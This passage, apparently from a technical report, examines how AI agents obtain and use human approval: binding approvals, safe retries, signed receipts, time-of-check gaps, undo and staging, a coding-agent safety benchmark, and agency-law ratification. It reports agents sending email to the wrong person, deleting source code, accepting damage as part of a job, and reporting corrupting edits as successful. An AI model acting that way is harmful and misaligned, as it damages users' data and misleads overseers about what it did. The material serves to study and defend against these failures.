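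Besides the deadline, the system needs checks on what the approval covers, how often it works, and whether the facts behind it still hold.

### From request to receipt

For the ticket, a careful system would work in this order:

1. Before asking, the software fixes the exact purchase, including the airline, flight, date, passenger, fare class and price.
2. It computes a digest of the purchase and stores it with the request. A digest is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different code.
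3. When the traveller says yes, the software records an approval that is good for one purchase.
4. Just before buying, it computes the digest again, compares it with the stored one, and rechecks the rules and the facts.
5. It marks the approval as used and sends the purchase.
6. It saves the airline's reply with the approval.

Fixing the action and storing its digest is called binding, because it ties the approval to one exact action. Binding can be hard because agents often work from descriptions. Pan and Hou's tools accept a phrase such as "downtown branch" and look up the matching store. If an approval covered only the phrase, the same lookup might return a different store in the morning, so their system also saves the store it found. Similarly, "the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon" may mean one flight when checked at 23:00 and another when checked at 07:04, so the approval request has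 to name the flight.

Two programs may also write the same purchase with its fields in different orders, which would give two digests. *Faramesh* avoids this by converting every call to a standard form before computing the digest. In its example, three versions of one email get the same digest despite differences in field order, a stray space and an empty extra field. Dropping a space is harmless in an email but could change a password or a file name, so the conversion rules have to suit the tool.

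The software should mark the approval as used before it sends the purchase. If it sent the purchase first and crashed before marking the approval, the approval would still look unused after a restart, and the software might buy a second ticket. A crash between marking and sending would leave the traveller with a used approval and no ticket, but the traveller would rather lose a €50 saving than pay €450 twice.

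Faramesh uses the digest of an action to track whether its approval has been used. In a test with a million duplicate requests from 64 concurrent workers, no action ran twice. The test ran on one computer with a local log, so it shows that the software handles simultaneous requests, but not what happens when the connection to an airline fails. However, an intentional repeat order, such as the same printer ink a month later, has the same digest as the old one and counts as a duplicate unless the policy allows repeats. Giving each approval its own random number avoids this problem.

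### Paying once after a crash

Suppose the software sends the purchase at 07:04 and crashes a second later. When it restarts at 07:06, it finds a used approval and no result, so it can't determine whether the traveller has a ticket.

The idempotency key described earlier lets the software try again safely:

1. Before sending anything, the software creates a key and saves it with the approval.
2. It sends the purchase with the key. The airline saves the key, charges the card, and stores the booking reference under the key.
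3. After the restart, the software finds the saved key and sends the same purchase with it.
4. If the airline already has the key, it returns the first booking reference and charges nothing. If it doesn't, the first order never arrived, and the airline sells the ticket now.

The traveller pays once in both cases. The retry is part of the same use of the approval, so the traveller doesn't have to approve it again.

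This fails if the software creates a new key after the restart, because the airline will treat the retry as a new order. Pan and Hou's system calculates the key from selected details of the call, so it can work out the same key again even if it loses the original. But the developer has to select those details carefully. If they leave out the passenger's name, an order for the partner's ticket on the same flight will return the traveller's booking. If they include the time of the attempt, every retry will get a new key and the airline will again see a new order.

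The protection also ends when the airline stops storing the key. With the 24-hour limit in Pan and Hou's system, a repair that takes a weekend could lead to a second payment. Even after a shorter delay, if the software restarts at 09:00 and the first order never arrived, a retry would make a new purchase almost two hours after the approval expired. Instead of retrying, the software should check whether the airline already has an order under that key.

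### OpenClaw's stored plan

OpenClaw uses binding for shell commands that its Gateway sends to another of the user's machines. When such a command needs approval, OpenClaw prepares a plan of the run before asking for approval and stores the plan with the request. After approval, the Gateway sends the stored plan to be run. If the program that requested the run has since changed the command, its working folder, or the agent or session it belongs to, the Gateway rejects the run as a mismatch.

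Suppose the agent asks to run a script called buy_ticket.py with a price limit of 450. If it raises the limit to 900 after asking, the Gateway rejects the run. Comparing commands won't reveal an edit to the script itself, so OpenClaw also tries to bind one local file. If that file changes between approval and execution, OpenClaw refuses to run it.

OpenClaw's documentation calls this file binding "best-effort". A script can load other files while it runs, and OpenClaw doesn't claim to follow every way a programming language loads code. If buy_ticket.py reads its fare rules from a second file, OpenClaw could miss an edit to that file. When OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to bind, it takes the safer option and refuses to create an approval for the run.

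The documentation describes only file changes made after approval. When a request waits overnight, most of the delay comes before approval, so a developer should test whether an edit during that wait also stops the run. Binding controls only what starts. Once the script is running, it can change any file its permissions allow.

The stored plan also contains no facts about the trip, so OpenClaw would run it unchanged at 07:04 even if the meeting had moved online.

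### Approvals signed by the approver

In OpenClaw, the Gateway both records and checks approvals, so anyone who controls it could write a false "allowed" into its records. Two proposals from July 2026 address this by having the approver sign the decision with a key that the approval service doesn't hold. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and these two expire in January 2027. Each draft's author works for a company named after the protocol that the draft describes.

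In Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, the approver signs a record that contains:

- a digest of the action
- a digest of the policy that applied to it
- the names of the agent and the approver
- a random number that works only once
- an expiry time, which in the sample is 15 minutes after the record was issued

In the recommended version, the signing key stays on the approver's phone or security key and works only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The approver signs refusals too, and a refusal is final. An agent can't approve its own action.

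A signature gives the most protection when the system that performs the action verifies it first, as when a bank's payment system checks it before sending a transfer. The protection is weaker when software between the agent and its payment credentials does the check, because anyone who controls that software can bypass it. It is weakest when nothing checks the signature before the action runs, so the signature can only serve as evidence afterward.

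Because the policy digest ties the ticket's approval to a specific policy, the approval wouldn't satisfy the new policy if the traveller's employer cut its spending limit at midnight. But the signature can't show that the fare has risen or the meeting has moved, because neither is part of the policy.

Schrock thinks the most serious risk is that the approver signs one action while the screen shows another. The draft requires the signing app to build its description from the exact data used to compute the digest. For the most valuable actions, it also requires a second display that the approval service doesn't control. These measures make deception harder, but a signature still can't prove what the approver saw. Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet implement three of the draft's rules, including the one on labeling how strongly a deployment enforces approvals.

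In *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), the agent signs a proposal called an Intent, which names the action, the permitted approvers, how many must agree, and a time limit. Each approver signs an answer tied to that Intent, so an old approval can't authorise a new action. If nobody answers in time, the default outcome stated in the Intent applies, and the approval service signs a record of it.

One of the draft's examples is a request to approve a payment to a supplier. The sample Intent describes it as "release vendor payout" and gives no amount. Kumaresan labels the examples illustrative and leaves the exact format to a separate specification, but a developer who copied this one would get a signed approval that doesn't limit the amount. Schrock's digest, by contrast, covers the amount and the account.

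The default outcome when nobody responds is rejection in both of Kumaresan's examples, but the draft's definition would also allow approval. Since the agent writes the Intent, an organisation should refuse any Intent that treats silence as approval.

Signatures would add little to the purchase of a €450 ticket, since an airline is unlikely to verify them. A company that requires two people to approve a large transfer would benefit more from them. Schrock recommends signatures only for rare, high-risk actions, to avoid approval fatigue.

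### Resuming the saved call or deciding again

After the traveller approves, the system can either carry out the saved purchase unchanged or first decide again whether to allow it.

Before Pan and Hou's system asks for approval, it checks the input's format, whether the agent's role may use the tool, whether the agent may act on that particular record, and how risky the action is. After approval, it resumes the saved call from where it stopped, using the saved details so that the call can't change while it waits. Pan and Hou don't describe repeating the earlier checks, so if a manager withdrew the agent's access to a store at midnight, an approval at 07:00 might still let the agent change that store's records.

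Faramesh treats a person's approval as new information, not as authorisation by itself, and evaluates the same action again under the current rules and facts. It can then permit the action, refuse it, or keep it waiting. Here too, the action can't change after it is permitted, because the permission is tied to the action's digest. The permission can also have a time limit, after which the system must evaluate the action again, and an operator can revoke the permission before the action runs.

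The ticket shows what each design gets wrong. In every row below, the traveller approves at 07:00.

| What changed overnight | Resume the saved call | Decide again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buys the ticket | Buys the ticket |
| The employer cut its limit to €400 | Buys it, over the limit | Refuses, although the traveller said yes |
| The meeting moved online, and the traveller didn't notice | Buys a useless ticket | Refuses, if it has the calendar and a rule about cancelled meetings |
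| The meeting moved online, but the traveller still wants to visit a friend in Lisbon | Buys the ticket | Refuses under the same rule, wrongly |

If the agent resumes the saved call, it does exactly what the traveller approved, even if the approval was based on facts from the night before. If it decides again, it catches the new limit and the cancelled meeting, but it can also overrule a traveller who knew about the change and had a good reason to go.

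Whether the system should overrule the traveller depends on who may waive the rule. The traveller can't waive the employer's limit, so the system should refuse the purchase and explain why. The rule about cancelled meetings exists only to protect the traveller from a mistake, so the traveller should be able to waive it.

The software needs a record of what the traveller saw to tell the last two rows apart. It should save the facts shown on the approval screen at 07:00 and compare the current facts with those, not with the facts from 23:00. If the screen showed that the meeting had moved and the traveller approved anyway, the software should go ahead. If the organiser moved the meeting at 07:02, the software should ask again. To avoid a new request for every small change, the traveller could approve a range, such as any fare up to €460 on that flight.

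A second decision is only as good as the information the system has. Faramesh's design notes advise against network lookups during the decision, so that the same inputs always give the same answer. Something else therefore has to fetch the fare and the calendar first, or the second decision will use last night's information.

The decision is quick enough that speed is a poor reason to skip it. In Faramesh's own benchmark, half of all decisions took under 2.3 milliseconds and 95% took under 10, not counting the time to fetch new facts. Neither paper tests the two designs against each other, so the choice between them has to be based on argument.

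For 13 of its 85 tools, Pan and Hou's system does reread the affected records after the action and compare them with what the agent intended. For the ticket, such a check would come after the airline had charged the card.

A system that refuses to carry out an action after a person has approved it also has to tell them at once. Otherwise, someone who has just approved a ticket purchase, for example, will assume they have a ticket.

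### When checking and acting are seconds apart

Programmers call the gap between checking a fact and relying on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a related flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, which could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Of the 39 papers on execution security that Rashidi reviewed, only two were mainly about time-of-check to time-of-use gaps.

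In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that each need at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of them vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed. They tested three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One rewrites the user's instructions to discourage risky plans. Another watches for risky pairs of tool calls and stops the agent before the second. The third combines the two calls into one tool, which removes the model's reasoning step between them.

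Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine test pages of their own and five real websites. The pages changed after the agent looked at them but before it acted. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents failed this test and every other test in which a value changed or something expired, such as a one-time password. Three agents withstood changes to the page's layout because they selected buttons by identity rather than by position on the screen.

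Jiang and colleagues then added two defences to one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI. One was a warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates. The other recorded every relevant change to the page while the model was planning, and cancelled the action if it found any.

| Defence | Study | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | Lilienthal and Hong | Vulnerable plans, out of 66 | 55 | 53 |
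| Watching for risky tool pairs | Lilienthal and Hong | Vulnerable plans detected | None | 14% |
| Fused tools | Lilienthal and Hong | Average gap between the calls | 1.70 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | Lilienthal and Hong | Executed runs with a vulnerability | 12% | 8% |
| Warning in the instructions | Jiang and colleagues | Cases in which the agent went wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Page check just before acting | Jiang and colleagues | Cases in which the agent went wrong | 100% | 0% |

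Telling the model to be careful barely helped in either study. A warning doesn't shorten the gap, and the model can't react to a change it hasn't seen. The defences that worked best changed the software around the model.

The drop from 12% to 8% is weak evidence, since it is only two or three of the 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain why only 12% of runs contained a vulnerability when 55 of the 66 plans did. The detector did better on the benchmark's own reference plans, but it still found only 25% of the vulnerable ones because it checked only the tool descriptions and not the user's request.

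The 0% result is more impressive because Jiang and colleagues ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. But the measure doesn't require the agent to finish its task, so an agent that always stopped would score equally well. The defence can also stop an agent because of a harmless change, such as a new advertisement. It then alerts the user, who isn't there to respond in an unwatched run.

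Neither defence eliminates the gap. Fused tools left 0.07 seconds between the calls, and the page check left about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

Both studies measured gaps of seconds within a single run, and neither included a wait for a person's approval, so applying them to an overnight wait is an inference. A fare or a meeting has far more time to change in eight hours than in ten seconds. The failure rates don't apply to an overnight wait, because the researchers timed the changes on the nine test pages to fall within the gap. The page monitor may not work overnight either, since it needs the page to stay open and the website may have logged the user out by morning. For the ticket, the software would have to load the page again at 07:00 and compare it with the saved values.

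Checking as late as possible, ideally as part of the action itself, still seems to be useful here. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition and perform it only if the condition still holds. Browsers don't offer this yet, but an airline could do something similar for the fare. The agent would order the flight at no more than €450, and the airline would check the fare and charge the card in one step. If the fare rose above €450 at 07:04, the airline would refuse the order. The airline can't check whether the meeting is still on, so the agent's software has to check the calendar just before it buys, which still leaves a short gap between the check and the purchase.

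## Acting first and seeking approval afterwards

In every check so far, the agent waits for the traveller's answer. The agent could instead buy the ticket at 23:00 and ask for approval at 07:00, but a traveller who says no would then have to try to undo the purchase.

### Judging results instead of proposals

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "post-facto validation" for this way of supervising language-model agents, in which the agent acts and a person then judges the outcome. It argues that people often find a result easier to judge than a proposed action. Code is hard to read, for example, but anyone can open a folder and see whether the right files are there.

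Acting without permission can go wrong. In Patil and colleagues' main example, a user asks an assistant to email their boss, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. They therefore add two safeguards. One is an undo, such as deleting a message that the agent posted in a work chat. The other is damage confinement, which limits the harm the agent can do when no undo exists. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

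The GoEx software looks up the undo for an action in a table. If the table has no entry, the software has the language model write one and records whether it worked. This is meant to let the model be "wrong at most once". One failure is fine for a calendar entry, but a single failed reversal of a bank transfer is expensive. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions whose undo they have supplied.

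GoEx's damage confinement is cruder. The software searches the user's request for service names and releases login details only for the services it finds, so a request that ends "and don't touch my bank account" might release the login details for the bank.

Patil and colleagues accept that judging outcomes isn't always best. They would rather taste a cake than check its recipe, but they think it may be better to check the process behind an audit report. A plane ticket is more like the cake, because the traveller can tell from the receipt whether it is for the right flight. If it isn't, the difficulty is getting the money back.

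### Reversal, compensation and staging

A true reversal puts everything back exactly as it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

- The system has saved the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to restore that state can do so without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions, but a ticket purchase can't, because the airline knows about it and only the airline can return the money.

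A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund. A traveller who is refunded gets most of the money back but may lose a fee.

Staging means preparing an action without letting it take effect. The agent could reserve a seat without paying, or write an email and leave it in an outbox. If the user approves in the morning, the approval is late but not retroactive, because the agent hasn't yet paid for the seat or sent the email.

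Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of these draft labels with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo, so the draft may be too optimistic. Even in the draft, only about one in seven of these tools are labelled restorable, the only class for which Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act first and notify the user afterwards.

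Several systems from 2026 can reverse an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a filesystem that by default saves a snapshot after every command, so the agent can return to an earlier state. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that saves the state before an action and can restore it if a user later finds the action harmful. STRATUS, which *POLAR* (2026) summarises, keeps a list of an agent's actions and uses a separate undo agent to reverse them.

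Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into small steps and pairs each step with an operation that offsets it. SagaLLM, from 2025, applies this to agents by preparing the offsetting actions before a failure and running them in reverse order after one. If a trip booking failed, it would cancel the seat reservation before the ticket. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also compensates for agents' tool calls and criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the inputs for the offsetting calls. A model that invents a booking number could cancel the wrong booking or none at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as one unit and rolls back or compensates for its effects if the result fails validation.

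*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages an agent's actions by making file changes in a separate copy and holding messages and other outgoing effects in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before it releases anything. This helps when each step looks harmless but the combination doesn't, as when an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message from the summary. In the team's own test of 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped all of them before release, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. YoloFS also stages changes, leaving the real files as they were until the user commits the changes. The agent can't commit them itself.

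| Method | Systems from 2026 | What happens if the user says no | What the system can't recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | YoloFS snapshots, Parallax, STRATUS | It restores the saved state | Effects outside that state, such as a sent email |
| Compensation | RAC, Agentic Transaction | It runs an offsetting action | Fees, lost time, and what other people did in the meantime |
| Staging | Cordon, YoloFS before a commit | It discards the prepared effect | Anything already released, and secrets the agent has already read |

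Most research on agents offers none of these. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* coded, only 27 include any way to roll back.

### An experiment on checking first and undoing later

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested both approaches on coding agents. Their own system, CAPER, handles each command in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
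2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. A second model, the approver, reads the user's task and a short report of what the command did.
4. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

This is a form of staging, since the agent can't build on a command until the approver has allowed it. With YoloFS, by contrast, the agent sees a summary of the changes after each command and decides for itself whether to undo them.

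The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary programming request can lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The harmful code is in a script or a compiled program, or is reached through a build file or a chain of scripts. Each YoloFS-Ext task is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool, to measure how often an approver blocks work it should allow.

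The evaluation compared CAPER with YoloFS; Claude Code's auto mode; CARE, which mainly applies fixed rules; and TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, three models that judge commands from text alone. Every run used the model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, except one in which DeepSeek-V3.2 worked without approval. Each system attempted each task once. "Completed" in the table means that the agent finished the task without causing harm.

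| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| No approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.7% | 31.9% | 91.2% | 2.9% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
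| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS, in Claude Code | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER, in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER, in SABER's own agent software | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between YoloFS and the version of CAPER that also ran in Claude Code. On tasks where tools hid the harm, CAPER, which checks before acting, had a lower rate of harm than YoloFS (6.9% versus 35.3%) and completed more tasks (40.2% versus 22.5%). On SABER, CAPER again had a lower rate of harm (10.0% versus 21.2%), but it completed fewer tasks (45.5% versus 54.1%).

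Undoing worked well when the agent tried it. With YoloFS, the agent reverted something in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden harm, and only three of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it reverted nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agent was worse at noticing that something needed undoing. In the original YoloFS evaluation, which used a different model, the agent accepted the damage in three of 11 tasks because it looked like part of the job. In one of them, a deployment script had deleted the source code folder.

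On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval at all (19.7%). Wu and colleagues say this is because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it. Their breakdown only partly supports this explanation. With YoloFS, harm from outgoing network connections rose from 9.6% to 19.2%, but harm from information leaks fell from 27.2% to 23.9%, and the destruction of files rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. SABER scores harm partly by which commands ran, so it may count a deletion that the agent later reversed. The overall gap is also only nine or ten tasks, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the two runs used different agent software.

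The experiment supports the claim that results are easier to judge than proposals, at least when a model is the judge. When CAPER's approver saw only the conversation and the proposed command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When it also saw a report of what the command had done, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

The experiment doesn't measure how people give retroactive approval, because the approver was a model and, in the YoloFS runs, the agent did the undoing. Wu and colleagues left out the last step of YoloFS, in which a person reviews the changes before committing them, so the 35.3% is damage that a reviewer could still have rejected. CAPER also checks earlier than YoloFS and uses a separate judge, so the results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of a second opinion.

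### Buying now or waiting until morning

A simple formula shows when acting first pays. Let *p* be the chance that the traveller would approve the purchase, *B* the gain if they would, and *L* the loss if they wouldn't and nobody can undo it. Let *u* be the chance that undoing works and *k* its cost. Acting now is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)[*uk* + (1 − *u*)*L*].

If *w* is the chance that the offer survives until the traveller answers, waiting is worth

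*pwB*.

For the ticket, *B* and *L* are still €50 and €450. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the airline no longer promises to keep the fare until 08:00, so there is only a 30% chance that it will still be available at 07:00. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × €50, or €13.50.

| | Buy at 23:00 | Wait until 07:00 |
|---|---|---|
| No refund, 30% chance the fare survives | €0 | €13.50 |
| Refund works 95% of the time and costs €20, 30% chance the fare survives | €40.85 | €13.50 |
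| Same refund, fare certain to survive | €40.85 | €45 |

With these numbers and a 30% chance that the fare will last, buying first is better if the refund works more than about 31% of the time. If the fare is certain to last, buying first can't be better than waiting, which brings the same gain without the mistakes. The free overnight reservation suggested earlier is also worth €45.

The formula assumes that a traveller who is asked first catches every unwanted purchase, which favours waiting, and that one who is asked afterwards spots every mistake in time for a refund, which favours acting. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) suggests that neither assumption is safe. People who reviewed an agent's finished work judged it correctly in 15 of 23 sessions when it was shown as a workflow, and in 7 of 23 when it was shown as a chat.

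Suppose the traveller catches 65% of unwanted purchases, whether the agent asks before or after buying. With the €20 refund and a 30% chance that the fare is still available after the wait, waiting is worth €8.78 and buying first is worth €26.55. Buying first is worth more unless the traveller catches fewer than about 21% of unwanted purchases afterwards.

The formula also leaves out everyone except the traveller. If an agent sends a client's records to the wrong company, the client is harmed, and refunding the user doesn't help the client. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that outsiders need their own way to challenge an agent's action, since they can't see the software that took it.

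### Why people keep what they would have refused

A traveller who values a ticket at €435 will refuse to pay €450 for it if the agent asks first. If the agent buys the ticket and asks afterwards, and cancelling costs €20, the traveller will keep it, because cancelling returns only €430. If the ticket is non-refundable, they will keep it even if it is worth only €5 to them.

In both cases, keeping the ticket is the sensible choice once the money has gone, so retroactive approval is poor evidence that the agent chose well. A system that widened an agent's standing permission after every approval would give the most freedom to agents whose purchases are hardest to return. The morning message should therefore let the traveller say separately whether they want to keep the ticket and whether they would have agreed to buy it.

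People may also judge finished actions more leniently because refusing feels awkward, or because they assume the agent had a good reason. *From Review to Reuse* can't test this because its participants reviewed only completed work. Wu and colleagues' study can't either, because it used no human judges. A direct test would show the same actions to two groups, one before the agent acted and one after, and ask both whether each action was right. Asking only whether to keep the result wouldn't separate leniency from a wish to avoid the trouble of cancelling.

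### What happens before the review

By 07:00 the agent may have spent eight hours building on a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the error became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

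Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment it has already made. A model labelled the runs, and the study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But it suggests that a reviewer who rejects the ticket should also check any plans the agent built around it.

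Some mistakes are hard for a reviewer to notice afterwards. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested edits that refer to line numbers, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If someone has added a line higher up in the file, the edit changes the wrong lines but still reports success. This corrupted 99.1% of the files in the test. Someone reviewing a list of completed edits in the morning would see nothing wrong. A check before the edit could have compared the old text with what the agent expected to find.

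Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that other people have since done on the result. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, then changed a different paragraph and restored the saved copy. The restore erased the later change in all four versions of the test. Software that merged the two versions of the file kept the later change, but it left the file as it was if both edits had changed the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added since. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent started, so a check for the old state would have passed.

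Some harm is complete before anyone reviews it. For example, the owner of a leaked password can change it, but can't undo whatever an attacker did with it overnight. Among the public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so these shares don't describe all mistakes by agents.

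### Deadlines, automatic reversal and spending caps

A review deadline is useful only if it falls while the action can still be undone. If the airline gives refunds until 09:00, a deadline of 08:30 leaves time to cancel. If refunds end at 05:00, a traveller who wakes at 07:00 can't get one, and *u* is zero. The agent should look up the refund period before it buys. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends sorting actions before deployment by whether people can reverse, compensate for or pause them, and requiring stronger checks in advance where recovery is impossible.

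The software also needs a rule for when the user misses the deadline to approve an action. Reversing every unapproved action is the closest option to failing closed after the agent has acted, but a traveller who oversleeps probably still wants the ticket. If there is a 90% chance that they do, keeping the ticket breaks even on average, while trying to cancel it loses €19.

If cancelling is certain to work, it is better than leaving the purchase alone only when

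*p* < (*L* − *k*)/(*L* + *B*),

which is 86% for the ticket. Imperfect cancellation changes the size of the benefit but not this threshold. Automatic reversal suits something like an extra server that the agent rented overnight, which costs more the longer it runs and which the agent can easily rent again. It suits shared files badly. Unless the software checks for later changes it may erase a colleague's work, and if it finds a conflict it has to wait for a person after all.

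A spending cap limits the total loss, whatever the agent gets wrong. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a budget approved in advance for actions that people can compensate for. If the cap resets every night, losses can still build up while the user is away: with a limit of €500 a night, an agent could spend €3,500 in a week before anyone looked. The cap works better if it counts all spending that nobody has reviewed yet. After buying a €450 ticket on Monday, the agent would then have only €50 left until the user approved the purchase. If the user stopped reviewing purchases, the agent would soon have to stop buying.

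A spending cap doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as an email to the wrong person. To prevent such mistakes, the user has to limit whom the agent can email or have it hold emails in the outbox until morning.

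## What later approval changes about responsibility

Suppose the agent buys the €450 ticket at 23:00 without permission, and the traveller presses "approve" at 07:00. The approval comes too late to permit the purchase, but it may affect who bears the cost if the trip is cancelled and whether the traveller can complain about the purchase. Courts dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed, because human assistants also exceed their instructions.

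### Adopting an act after it is done

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. A principal ratifies an act by choosing to be bound by something the agent did without authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that courts often follow, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another" (quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*). A ratified act has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised.

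A human assistant who has no authority to buy tickets might order one in the traveller's name at 23:00. If the traveller ratifies the purchase at 07:00, the law treats the contract as binding from 23:00, so the traveller must pay the fare and the airline must provide the seat. The traveller also usually gives up any claim against the assistant for exceeding instructions.

But ratification doesn't change what the assistant was entitled to believe at 23:00. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority only if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. An assistant with no grounds for that belief acted without actual authority, even if the traveller is happy with the result in the morning.

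In *Ratification*, DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, compares the principal's position to holding an option. The traveller can adopt the purchase if the fare has risen to €600 by 07:00, or disown it and buy again if the fare has fallen to €300. Meanwhile, the airline may have turned away another passenger because it thought it had a sale. Much of the law of ratification exists to stop principals from exploiting this advantage.

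### What a valid ratification needs

To ratify an act, the principal must know all the material facts and approve that specific act. DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled a claim for a man injured in a car accident for $25,000 without the man's permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The man then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for clients. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that this wasn't clear without more facts, because nothing in the papers he signed indicated that taking the money would approve what his lawyer had done.

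*Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. Clicking "approve all" under a list of 14 overnight actions looks weak by this standard. So does an approval that a traveller gives before learning that the ticket is non-refundable.

The person who acted must also have been acting for the principal, or claiming to. In the case the American Law Institute summarises, a company called AC Referral sent an unlawful text message. AC Referral wasn't a party to the suit, but the plaintiff claimed the five defendants had ratified the message. The court held that they couldn't ratify the act of someone who was not their agent in this sense.

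Most legal systems don't let a principal ratify only the favourable parts of a deal, so the traveller can't keep the seat and reject the cancellation terms. Ratifying also makes the traveller responsible for how the agent got the deal. If the assistant lied about the traveller's age to get a student fare, the traveller becomes answerable to the airline for the lie. Software agents can misstate facts in web forms, so a morning review should show what the agent told the seller as well as what it bought.

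Countries differ most over timing. DeMott's comparison dates from about 2009, so a lawyer should check each rule before relying on it.

| | May the seller withdraw before the buyer ratifies? | How long does the buyer have? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Until ratifying would be unfair to the seller or other outsiders |
| England | No, because ratification reaches back past the withdrawal | A reasonable time |
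| Germany | Yes, if the seller didn't know the agent lacked authority | Two weeks after the seller demands an answer |
| Netherlands | Not merely to take a better offer | A reasonable period after the seller demands an answer |

If the airline cancelled an unauthorised order at 06:00 and the traveller approved it at 07:00, the approval would bind the airline under the English rule but not under the American one.

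### When silence or keeping the benefit counts

According to DeMott, a principal who learns all the facts doesn't consent merely by staying silent. But silence can count as consent when past dealings give it that meaning. If the traveller has accepted a dozen of the assistant's purchases from the same airline without comment, the airline may reasonably take another silence as a yes. Keeping the benefit can also count as consent. A traveller who learns about the ticket and then flies on it has adopted the purchase, whichever button they pressed on the phone. But keeping the benefit may not show consent if the person didn't know the details or had a separate right to it, as the client in *Siener* may have had to the fund's money. South African courts are especially cautious, and find ratification only if no other reasonable explanation fits the principal's conduct.

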